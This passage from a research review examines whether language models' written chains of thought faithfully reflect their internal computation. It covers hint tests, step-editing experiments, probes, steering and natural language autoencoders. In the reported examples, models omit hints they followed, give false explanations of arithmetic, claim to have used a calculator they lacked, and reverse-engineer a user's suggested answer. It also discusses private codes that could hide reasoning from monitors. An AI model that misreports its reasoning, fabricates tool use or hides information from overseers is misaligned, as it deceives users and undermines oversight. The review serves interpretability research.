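Young's questions mostly test knowledge. He cites a 2025 study of deduction in which Elijah Cornish and Anna Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 hints on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones.

In a deduction problem, only a hint towards a wrong answer conflicts with the rules. To get from the broken chain to "yes", the text has to cite the professor, contradict itself, or include a step that doesn't follow, such as one from C to D. A logic checker could find that step even if the text never mentioned the professor.

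A hint towards the right answer may not leave any such evidence. In the running example, a model could write the same valid four-step proof whether it had applied the rules or followed the professor's hint. Checking the logic can't distinguish the two cases, and R1 hardly ever acknowledged hints of this kind. The 2% figure is hard to interpret, though, because R1 would have solved some of the puzzles without the hint, and in those cases it had no need to mention it.

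### Editing the written steps

Tamera Lanham and colleagues edited chains of thought written by Claude models in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Their main edits would look like this in the running example, where the model has written A→B, B→C, C→D, D→E:

- Cutting: keep A→B and B→C, delete the rest, and ask for the answer.
- Corrupting: change C→D to C→K, delete what follows, and let the model continue from there.
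- Paraphrasing: reword the first steps as "B follows from A, and that gives us C", and let the model continue.
- Filling: replace all the steps with dots.

If a model's answer stays the same when researchers cut its reasoning steps, corrupt them or replace them with dots, the answer probably didn't depend on their content. Lanham and colleagues found that how much answers depended on the steps varied widely between tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) adds that the signs of unfaithfulness were strongest in larger models, but that later researchers found chains of thought tend to be faithful when a model needs them to do the task. The theorems about single forward passes give reason to expect this later finding.

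Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, use three edits to separate different faults. If removing the chain of thought makes no difference, the model didn't need it. If a paraphrase spoils the answer, the model may be using the words as a private code. If reasoning about an unrelated problem works just as well, the benefit may come from having more positions to compute in, as with filler tokens. For removal, the score is

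$$\frac{\log p_{\text{original}}-\log p_{\text{removed}}}{-(\log p_{\text{original}}+\log p_{\text{removed}})}$$

where each $p$ is the probability of the model's original answer. A score of 0 means that removal has no effect, and scores near 1 are supposed to mean that the text is necessary. If the probability falls from 90% to 50%, the score is 0.74. But a fall from 99% to 90% gives a higher score, 0.83, even though the model would still give the same answer nine times out of ten without any reasoning. The score is therefore hard to interpret without the probabilities behind it.

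To check their tests, Liu and colleagues trained models to have each fault. For example, they trained one on chains of thought that used a fixed code in place of the usual numbers and key words.

A drop in accuracy on the paraphrase test doesn't prove that the reasoning contains a hidden code. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found that paraphrasing made models less accurate and shortened their reasoning. They point out that the paraphrases had removed expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "let me check", which often come just before a model corrects itself.

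### Recovering from a planted error

A model that continues writing after an edit may recover before it answers. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied this by corrupting one step, deleting everything after it, and letting the model continue. Suppose the edit changes C→D to C→K in the running example. The model might continue from D without mentioning the error, point out the error and correct it, or continue from K and wrongly answer "no".

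Jia and Mu tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, each only on questions it had answered correctly before the edit. The table shows the results for Google's Gemma-2-9B.

| Questions | Accuracy before any edit | Wrong answers after the planted error |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General and academic knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Difficult reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 40.9% |

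They conclude that the written steps have little effect on the answer when a task is easy for the model and start to matter as it gets harder. The three sets differ in other ways, such as their format and the type of error planted, so the knowledge questions, which all have four options, are better evidence. On those questions, the share of wrong answers ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in "global facts".

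The true differences may be smaller than the table suggests. Two people checked a random sample by hand and found that the planted error had led to a wrong answer in 0% of the mathematics cases, 15% of the knowledge cases and 24% of the difficult reasoning cases. Based on the automatic labels, that last figure was 44%.

If the model still reaches the right answer after an edit corrupts a step, the answer didn't depend on that step, but it may have depended on what the model wrote afterwards. In the running example, the model might write "the rule is actually C→D", then D→E, then "yes", and the answer may well depend on these new steps. Jia and Mu say that a right answer in this case means the written chain did not causally determine it, which is too strong a conclusion.

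Von Recum and colleagues provide some evidence that written reasoning helps produce the answer. They edited the reasoning of nine models with up to 32 billion weights, on problems in mathematics, science and logic. The edits included a wrong step, an invented fact, a burst of random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia. The models usually recovered, and larger ones did so more reliably, but irrelevant or misleading insertions could make the reasoning more than 200% longer. This increase would be surprising if the text played no part in producing the answer. To find out whether a model could have recovered without writing more, an experimenter would have to make it answer immediately after the edit.

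When the planted error leads to a wrong answer, the text has influenced the result, but this doesn't show that the original text described the model's reasoning correctly. Jia and Mu acknowledge that they test whether the text affects the answer, not whether it reflects the computation that produced the text.

### Where in the chain an edit matters

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured the influence of individual steps. They corrupted one step, deleted all the later ones, and had the model answer at once. Their measure is based on the margin $L$, the amount by which the score for the right answer exceeds the score for the best alternative:

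$$\text{influence}=\frac{L_{\text{clean}}-L_{\text{corrupted}}}{|L_{\text{clean}}|}\times 100$$

If corrupting a step reduces the margin from 4 to 1, the influence is 75. If the margin rises to 6 instead, the influence is −50, meaning the model became more confident in the right answer after the step was corrupted.

They tested three models on school mathematics, matching brackets, and the PrOntoQA deduction problems from the previous section, with 100 problems per task. They conclude that influence peaks 70–85% of the way through the chain, and that later steps contribute little or do harm. The table shows which step had the most influence.

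| Task | Steps in the chain | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Matching brackets | 12 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| PrOntoQA | 16 | 16 | 16 | 11 |

By these figures, only three of the nine peaks fall between 70% and 85%. On the deduction task, two of the three models peaked at the last step, so there were no later steps where influence could decline. This is unsurprising, because the last step of a PrOntoQA proof states the conclusion.

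The models also differed greatly in how much they relied on the text for deduction. The average influence of a step on PrOntoQA was 84.3 for DeepSeek-Coder, 20.6 for Llama and −52.5 for Gemma, although all three answered at least 99% of the problems correctly. We can therefore infer almost nothing from a model's accuracy about whether it uses its written proof.

Ye and colleagues describe Gemma's text as an after-the-fact rationalization. This may be right, but the type of corruption could also have contributed to the result. On PrOntoQA, they changed sentences such as "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus". The word "no" might push a model towards "False" regardless of the argument, which would raise its confidence whenever "False" was the right answer. Separate results for true and false conclusions would help settle this.

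Other experiments seem to show the opposite effect of position. Von Recum and colleagues found that early edits did more harm than late ones. In Jia and Mu's experiments with Gemma, an error a quarter of the way through led to a wrong answer 33.5% of the time, compared with 27.4% at the halfway point and 22.5% at three-quarters. But in both studies the model could continue writing, so an early error could affect more later steps. Ye and colleagues made the model answer immediately, so a late error came just before the answer and no later step could correct it. There may be no general pattern in how a step's position affects its influence, because the result depends on what the model can do after the edit.

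### Incomplete or unfaithful

Barez and colleagues conclude from tests like these that a chain of thought isn't enough to explain a model's answer unless someone verifies it independently. Besides the hint experiments, they cite cases in which a model corrects an error without saying so. In one, the model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 but later uses the correct value, 13. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's. They also worry about how researchers use chain of thought, and estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that use it treat it as a way to interpret models.

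Zaman and Srivastava reply that the hint experiments can't support so broad a conclusion, because leaving out a hint may only make an account incomplete. Here is a case in which they would be right. Suppose a model working on the running example writes A→B and B→C, overlooks C→D, and answers "no". With the professor's remark in the prompt, it searches the rules more thoroughly, writes all four steps, and answers "yes". It doesn't mention the professor. An experimenter then combines the two prompts and the two texts in different ways:

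| Professor's remark in the prompt | Chain of thought | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| No | Short | 10% |
| Yes | Short | 15% |
| No | Four steps | 90% |

Adding the remark without changing the text raises the probability by only 5 percentage points (the direct effect). Changing the text without adding the remark raises it by 80 points (the indirect effect). The text is faithful because the four steps produced the answer, but it is incomplete because the model would not have written them without the remark. If the sizes of the two effects had been swapped, the remark would have changed the answer without going through the text, and the four steps would be a false account of why the model said "yes".

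Zaman and Srivastava ran this analysis on three small models, using general-knowledge questions and chains of thought that didn't mention the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for every model and every set of questions. When the prompt contained the answer as metadata, the direct effect was generally larger, so the written reasoning explains less of the change there. They also replaced whole chains of thought with three dots. For many combinations of model and hint, this changed the answer in over 20% of the cases the hint test had counted as unfaithful.

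These results show that a text can affect the answer without mentioning the hint, but not that the text is an honest record of reasoning. Some chains of thought state an answer, which a model could simply copy. A rationalization in the text can also affect the answer. Suppose the professor's remark leads a model to invent the rule C→D in the broken chain, and the model then answers "yes" because of that written step. The indirect effect could be just as large as before. "Incomplete" seems too mild for this text, because it presents an invented rule as the reason for an answer that came from the professor.

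Zaman and Srivastava's other main argument uses a measure called faithful@k. They reason that if a model leaves out the hint only because its account is compressed, it should mention the hint in some of its attempts. They therefore generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the probability that at least one of $k$ responses would acknowledge the hint:

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

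Here $n$ is the number of responses that switched to the hinted answer, and $c$ is the number of those that acknowledged the hint. The fraction is the probability that none of $k$ responses chosen at random from the $n$ acknowledged the hint. With the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B reached almost 0.9 at $k=16$, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With the other hints, taking more responses made almost no difference for the small models. For Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, taking more responses helped with every hint, but most with the professor hint.

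This is weaker evidence than it appears. If 10 out of 100 responses acknowledge the hint, faithful@16 is about 0.84, but a user who reads only one response has a 90% chance of getting one that doesn't acknowledge it.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that the difference between hints counts against the idea that models are occasionally faithful by chance. But faithful@k depends only on how often responses acknowledge the hint. If they almost never do, the curve will be almost flat whatever the reason, so the measure can't show whether responses that don't acknowledge the hint are incomplete or false.

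The program that judged the responses was also unreliable. Only 36% of the texts it marked as acknowledging the hint actually did, and more responses mean more chances for this error. Zaman and Srivastava repeated some of their other tests on texts without any of the hint's words and got the same results, but that check doesn't remove the errors from faithful@k.

Their distinction between incomplete and unfaithful accounts is still sound, and the direct and indirect effects are a good way to apply it. But not every text that fails a hint test is merely incomplete. Young's results suggest that many texts mention the professor and then give other reasons for the answer, which is a different fault from leaving him out.

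### How people explain their choices

People also overlook influences on their decisions. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the one furthest to the right. The shoppers gave reasons such as quality, and none mentioned position. This is much like Turpin and colleagues' experiment with the order of the options.

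In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces in photographs, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the swap, a failure the researchers called choice blindness. Some justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

These experiments don't show that all such reports are worthless. When Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the choice-blindness experiment in 2013, they first guided some people in carefully recalling how they had chosen, and those people noticed most of the swaps. In both original experiments, researchers also asked for reasons after the choice, so the reports didn't meet Ericsson and Simon's conditions for reliability.

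The human results are therefore closer to a model's after-the-fact explanations than to its chain of thought. For a fairer comparison with the hint tests, an experimenter could give people the broken chain and the professor's remark, ask them to think aloud, and count how many of those who answered "yes" had mentioned the professor before answering.

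## Written reasoning compared with internal computation in the same model

Editing a chain of thought can show that the answer depends on the text, but not that the text correctly describes how the model computed the answer. To check the description, researchers need to compare what the model wrote with its internal computation for the same answer. Several studies examine both, mostly on arithmetic or general knowledge.

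### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, using the same kind of attribution graph as for the Dallas question. The model worked along two paths at once:

- One path estimated the size of the total. It combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" and arrived at a total near 92.
- The other path found the last digit. It combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and arrived at a total ending in 5.

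The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens. In the graph, the tens digit comes from the estimate of the total's size, not from a carried 1.

The last-digit features also became active in a citation to the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict that volume 36 appeared in 1995. The year is 1959 + 36, so the last digits are again 9 and 6. When the researchers replaced the features for "6 plus 9" with those for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the labels correctly describe what the features do.

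A program checking the model's explanation would find no error, because carrying the 1 is a correct way to get 95. The explanation is also partly true of the model's own computation, which did use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the rest is false because the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations but learned to add by a separate process.

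This explanation came after the answer. The remaining studies in this section concern chains of thought, which can help to produce one.

### Steps computed, made up and worked backwards

Lindsey and colleagues also traced three chains of thought by the same model. In one, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph shows it finding the square root of 64, as its written reasoning suggests.

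In another example, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it didn't have one. The graph shows no sign of a calculation, and the number seems to be a guess. The method can miss parts of a computation, though, so the model may have had some basis for favouring certain digits.

The last example used the same cosine, but the user said they had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The graph shows that the model divided 4 by 5 and wrote a cosine starting with 0.8, so that the next step, multiplying by 5, would give the user's answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", the model's output shifted away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, the chain of thought consistently arrived at the new one. Changing the suggestion in the square-root problem did not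 affect the result.

Working backwards can be sound. The tree network in an earlier section also started from the goal, but each of its steps had to match a rule it had been given. Claude's backward step used only the suggested answer and the multiplication, not the actual cosine. In this, Claude resembles the imagined model that invented C→D to reach the professor's "yes".

These examples show that all three things can happen in one model, but not how often. The researchers chose the prompts with a clear idea of what they might find. Their graphs also don't show why the model used the suggested answer, because they leave out how the model computes its attention patterns.

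### Reading an answer before the model writes it

Tracing a graph takes a lot of work for each prompt. It takes less work to train a probe, a simple program that predicts some fact from a model's activations. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations just before it began to reason in writing.

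They tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights on four kinds of yes-or-no question. For each model and task, they averaged the activations from training examples where the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

$$\mathbf{w}=\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{yes}}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{no}}$$

The resulting direction, $\mathbf{w}$, points from "no" towards "yes". For example, if the averages were (3, 1) for "yes" and (1, 1) for "no", $\mathbf{w}$ would be (2, 0), and only the first number would help to separate the answers. For a new question, the probe measures how closely the activation points along $\mathbf{w}$.

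The usual score for such a probe is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. A useless probe scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B.

| Task | Accuracy without written reasoning | Accuracy with it | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
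| Judging statements about sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

On the first two tasks, written reasoning hardly changes the models' accuracy, and the probe can predict the answer almost perfectly before the reasoning starts. On the deduction task, written reasoning improves accuracy the most, and the probe is least accurate. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models work out the answer to this task while writing.

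This fits Gemma 2 9B, but the probe may have done badly on Gemma 2 2B because that model was often guessing. Gemma 2 2B had the lowest AUC on deduction, 0.688, and written reasoning didn't improve its accuracy, which was 62.4% without it and 62.2% with it.

### Why an early answer may not be final

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the answer, but not that the model uses that information, as Ye and colleagues note about their own probes. For example, Jia and Mu's probes could detect how strongly an answer would depend on the written steps, but pushing the activations along the probes' directions did not reliably change that dependence.

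Even if the model uses the information, it may be only a provisional answer. Suppose the arrow-spotting shortcut makes a network lean towards "yes" on the running example. A probe predicts "yes", and the network then writes out the four steps and answers "yes". The prediction was right, but the written steps still had a function, because on the broken chain they could have changed the network's answer.

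Cox and colleagues found something like this with anachronisms. Probes read the answer almost perfectly in all five models, yet replacing the chain of thought with a misleading one changed more than half of the correct answers the researchers sampled. So the text could still change an answer that a probe could read.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that involves no editing. DeepSeek-R1 had to work out what a line of code would print in Python 3. A probe showed it favouring the Python 2 answer, with confidence rising to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38, the model wrote about the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. Stopping the model when confidence reached 90% would have produced the wrong answer.

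### Pushing a model towards the other answer

To find out whether the direction $\mathbf{w}$ affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the activations while the model wrote:

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}+\alpha\,\mathbf{w}$$

This intervention is called steering. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the answer towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". As a control, the researchers pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to $\mathbf{w}$. A strong enough push in any direction can reduce a model to guessing, which would change about half of its yes-or-no answers. Steering along $\mathbf{w}$ changed more answers than the control did, especially in the two largest models.

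The researchers then had another model, GPT-5-mini, judge the reasoning behind the changed answers. In some cases, the new answer followed from a false premise that the steered model had stated. For example, it justified one answer about sport by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, its premises were true but the new answer didn't follow from them. Sometimes the premises were false and the answer didn't follow from them either, and this was most common in the deduction problems.

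In the broken chain, where the question is whether A→F follows, a model steered towards "yes" might invent the rule C→D and continue through D→E and E→F. Or it might correctly trace the chain to K and then answer "yes" anyway. A logic checker with access to the original rules would catch both mistakes, but only the second leaves the answer unsupported by the written steps. In the first case, the invented rule could be what leads the model to "yes", so steering may affect the answer by changing the written steps.

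It is less clear that the experiment changed a decision the model had made before writing. The researchers steered at every position after the prompt, including where the model wrote its answer, so part of the effect may come from steering the final word directly. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering just before the answer. Steering rarely changed the answers of the one model they tested that was trained to reason at length.

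*Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) reports that probes can also detect from a model's activations when it is following a hint, both before and after it writes its reasoning, even if the text gives other reasons.

### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana and colleagues compared written reasoning with internal computation throughout long chains of thought by DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion weights) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). At each point, they tried to predict the final answer by probing the model's internals, by cutting off the reasoning and making the model answer immediately, and by asking another model to judge from the text alone whether the first had settled on an answer.

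The probes had to combine activations from many positions, because ordinary probes, which read a single position, did little better than chance. On questions of general and academic knowledge, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the text showed which answer the model would give. In 215 of 522 responses by R1, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

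The researchers measured the difference between how quickly the probe and the reader of the text improved as the reasoning went on. A difference near 0 means that they improved at about the same rate. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on the knowledge questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, a smaller contrast between the two sets of questions.

The researchers call reasoning "performative" if the model is already confident but writes as though it were undecided. The term seems to fit one case, in which R1 went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed the same. But a confident model might also be checking its answer, and most checks don't change anything. Stopping R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on the knowledge questions and kept 97% of the original performance. The small loss suggests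 the rest of the text occasionally mattered.

Expressions of doubt in the written reasoning were also related to internal confidence. Reconsideration, backtracking and sudden realizations appeared about twice as often per step in R1's text when the probe wasn't highly confident throughout. It's unclear whether the written doubt or the changes in confidence came first. In R1, changes in confidence sometimes preceded the doubt, while in GPT-OSS the doubt tended to come first. These patterns changed when the researchers counted events over longer or shorter stretches of text.

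In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that a model often moves from tentative guesses to a stable answer in a single step. Later steps leave the answer's probability unchanged, and stopping at this boundary shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little effect on performance. In the running example, the boundary might come when the model writes D→E. If the model then rechecked the whole chain, the recheck would not affect its answer, but the steps leading to D→E would.

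The effect of difficulty also appears when researchers edit the text. Jia and Mu analyzed 28,584 continuations of text with planted errors. Task difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation their statistical analysis could explain, and the type of error accounted for 0.8%.

### When an edit changes the mechanism

An experimenter who edits a written step assumes that the model will go on treating the text as it normally would. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, found that this assumption can fail. They studied GPT-OSS-20B as it added pairs of three-digit numbers, using 256 chains of thought in a standard format. For 111 + 435, the main steps were:

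111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546

If the model uses each step to produce the next, changing 511 to 611 in one step should change 541 to 641 in the next. Across the five steps tested, the next number changed to match the edit only 39.3% of the time on average. Taken alone, this suggests that the written steps contribute little.

The number 511 appears twice, so editing only one copy makes the text inconsistent. The table shows how often the next sum used the edited number.

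| What the researchers changed | Next sum followed the edit |
|---|---|
| First 511 only | 9.4% |
| Second 511 only | 21.1% |
| Both | 100% |

When the two copies agreed, the model always used them, even though the original problem was still in the prompt and implied a different number. The reply to the user followed the same pattern. Before replying, the model wrote the total in two concluding sentences. Changing only the second total never affected the reply, while changing both affected it 99.2% of the time.

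To find out why single edits had so little effect, the researchers recorded which positions the attention heads attended to in unedited runs on other problems. They then edited the second 511 and forced the heads to attend to the same positions. The next sum followed the edit 73.3% of the time. When they used attention patterns from edited runs instead, the figure was 14.7%, so the forcing itself doesn't explain the increase. The model seems to detect the inconsistency and take the number from other sources.

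Forcing attention is also an intervention, and it may put the network into unusual states. Still, the experiment comes close to the test needed in the case of the two routes to "yes", where one route had to stay disabled while the other was tested. It suggests that the model relies heavily on the written number in an ordinary run, and that a single edit hides this by making the model switch to another route.

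Some of the text seems to be mere justification. The researchers let the model continue after an edit and classified 60 of the continuations by hand. In 73.3%, the model pointed out the error and corrected it. In 13.3%, it carried the error through to a wrong total but then gave the right answer anyway. In one of these, its steps ended with 598 + 3 = 601, but it wrote that the sum was 901, so the text can't have been the source of that answer. However, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified all 3,072 continuations, it put only 6.0% in this second group.

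Kang and colleagues distinguish causing an answer from justifying it. Someone who remembers that 4 + 7 is 11 might write out the working only because a teacher asked for it, so the working justifies the answer but doesn't cause it. In a good explanation, each step does both. Kang and colleagues conclude that the model's steps are a mixture, and that the experiments used to measure the mixture can change it.

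This affects many of the editing experiments in the previous section. A model may ignore a change from C→D to C→K because the original rule is still in the prompt and contradicts the edit. A better test would change the rule and the written step together. That would show whether the model follows a consistent text, but not whether it relies on the step or the rule.

### Shared concepts and what they cause

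In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two runs of the same model, one where it answered immediately and one where it answered after a chain of thought. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation down into a few features from a large learned set, and treated these features as the model's concepts.

The researchers tested five models with up to about 9 billion weights on four sets of questions, including LogiQA, which tests reasoning about short passages. For each question where the two runs gave the same answer, they identified the concepts active in both runs as the model answered. They then removed those concepts from the direct run and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

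Removing the shared concepts had a large effect, while removing the same number of other active concepts, chosen at random, had almost none. But the amount of overlap was a poor predictor of the effect's size. The effect was large for about 54% of questions with above-average overlap, when 50% would be expected by chance. So a researcher who finds similar activations in the two runs can't assume that the similarity matters much for the answer.

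The researchers treat a large fall in probability as evidence that the chain of thought is faithful, but neither run tests whether the written steps produced the answer. If the model's answer was fixed before it wrote anything and the text had no effect on that answer, the model would probably still use much the same concepts in both runs, and removing them would lower the probability just as much.

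They also found that some important concepts never appeared in the written reasoning. In a question about Chinese folk art, one shared feature responded to Chinese names written in the Roman alphabet and another to text translated from Chinese. It would be odd to call the written argument unfaithful for omitting these features, since they describe the passage and are not reasons for the answer. Whether an omission matters depends on what the concept contributes to the answer, which a count of unmentioned concepts doesn't measure.

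### Larger and smaller models

Boppana and colleagues compared R1 with smaller models trained to imitate it and found that larger models tended to have a readable answer earlier, so more of their text was for show. Wang and colleagues found that larger models were generally more faithful by their measure. Both results can be true despite the apparent conflict, because a model that can answer without written reasoning is likely to depend on the same concepts with or without it.

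In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein gave Pythia models school mathematics problems with a chain-of-thought prompt, which contained three worked examples, and a direct prompt, which contained none. They copied features from the chain-of-thought run into the direct run, taking them before the model had written anything. This made the correct answer more probable in Pythia-2.8B but had no reliable effect in Pythia-70M. They conclude that chain of thought makes reasoning more faithful in large enough models. The result shows that worked examples change a larger model's activations in a useful way, but it does not show whether the model's own written steps are true.

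How hard a problem is depends on the model, so these results may not hold for newer models. GPT-6 Astra can answer questions that require up to ten look-ups without writing out its reasoning, and it would find many of the problems easy that a small model can solve only by writing out its reasoning. Its written reasoning on those problems could well have no effect on its answers, though none of these experiments tested it.

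### How much of this applies to deduction

The most direct evidence about deduction comes from Cox and colleagues. The AUC for predicting answers to logical deduction questions from activations before any writing ranged from 0.688 to 0.878 across their five models, so the activations only partly predicted the answer. When they replaced the chain of thought with dots, no more than 20% of the deduction answers changed in any model, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models needed the text. However, the accuracy figures for Gemma 2 9B imply that at least 27% of the answers it got right with reasoning would be wrong without it. The gap may arise because the researchers replaced only 50 chains of thought per model and used a different prompt.

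The finding about difficulty probably carries over, because the theorems about single forward passes independently support it. A large model may have the answer to a short chain of one-premise rules before it writes, as it may with an easy knowledge question. A long Horn problem is more like the hard science questions. The model may start with a guess, but it has to store intermediate results somewhere to solve such problems reliably.

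The arithmetic results are less certain to apply to chains of arbitrary letters. Claude's two paths are possible because addition has a small set of facts that a model can memorize, such as 6 + 9 = 15. A chain of arbitrary letters has no such facts, so the model has to get the links from the prompt. But the addition case shows that a model can say it used a standard method when it used another. If Astra joins links in pairs, for instance, it might still say it follows them one at a time.

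None of these studies traces the circuit behind a large model's written deduction. In the running example, researchers could make the swap suggested earlier, changing the internal state from "the chain from A has reached C" to "the chain from A has reached K" just before the model writes its next step, without changing the prompt or the text already written. If the model continued with K→F and answered "no", the state would be affecting both the written steps and the answer. If it continued with C→D but still answered "no", the written steps and the answer would have come from different computations.

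## Turning activations into sentences

To swap "the chain from A has reached C" for "the chain from A has reached K", a researcher first has to know which activations carry that information. Labelling internal states by hand is slow, as the Dallas study showed, so several groups have built tools that automatically describe activations in words. These tools seem to combine both kinds of explanation, since they produce a verbal account from the internals, but that account may still be false.

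### Text that has to rebuild an activation

Nobody knows in advance what an activation means, so there are no correct descriptions to train a model on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, get around this by judging a description by whether another model can rebuild the activation from it. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of a verbalizer, which turns activations into text, and a reconstructor, which turns text back into activations. Both start as copies of the model under study. One round of training goes like this:

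1. The researchers run the model on some text and save an activation from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through.
2. The verbalizer receives this activation in place of one token of a fixed prompt, and writes four or five short passages about it.
3. The reconstructor reads only those passages and outputs its estimate of the activation.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring its estimate closer to the original. It also rewards the verbalizer for passages that lead to a small error.

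Both parts are trained to reduce the same error:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt one, the bars with the exponent give the squared distance between them, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many activations and descriptions. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert^2\right]}$$

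where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A small example shows what a score of 0.8 can leave out. Suppose each activation has only two numbers. The first depends on whether the problem uses arrows or ordinary sentences, and the second on which letter the chain has reached. Suppose also that the verbalizer mentions only the format.

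| Problem | Activation | Rebuilt from the format alone |
|---|---|---|
| Arrows, chain has reached C | (2, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Arrows, chain has reached K | (2, −1) | (2, 0) |
| Sentences, chain has reached C | (−2, 1) | (−2, 0) |
| Sentences, chain has reached K | (−2, −1) | (−2, 0) |

The average activation is (0, 0), and each activation's squared distance from it is 2² + 1² = 5. Each rebuilt activation has a squared error of 1, so the FVE is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The description gets this score without mentioning the letter, even though the letter determines the answer. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and one step of a deduction may account for very little of their variation.

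The training error does not depend on whether the text is readable, and in some early runs the verbalizer's output became garbled while the FVE rose. The researchers therefore first train both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its starting style. The descriptions read like reports of thoughts partly because the verbalizer was first trained on summaries written that way.

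The two parts could still develop a private code, in which ordinary-looking sentences carry hidden information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) instead tests the text on a reconstructor that did not train with the verbalizer. Wording that helps only the original reconstructor belongs to a private code.

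### Rabbits, mice and invented details

The best-known test of an NLA uses a rhyming couplet. Claude Opus 4.6 received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and usually ended the next line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the verbalizer's text mentioned rabbits repeatedly.

To test whether this plan affected the poem, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the text, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model's real activation at the line break. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. The edit worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

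The push might have made the word "mouse" more likely whatever the model was planning. A second experiment is less open to this objection. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random push. However, the model's original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public service.

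NLAs also produce false claims. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of the text about the carrot poem, which quoted an invented line about "wearing my white jacket". For a passage on Korean history, the verbalizer's text named a source that the passage didn't mention. Broad themes were right more often than details like these, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though reconstruction improved.

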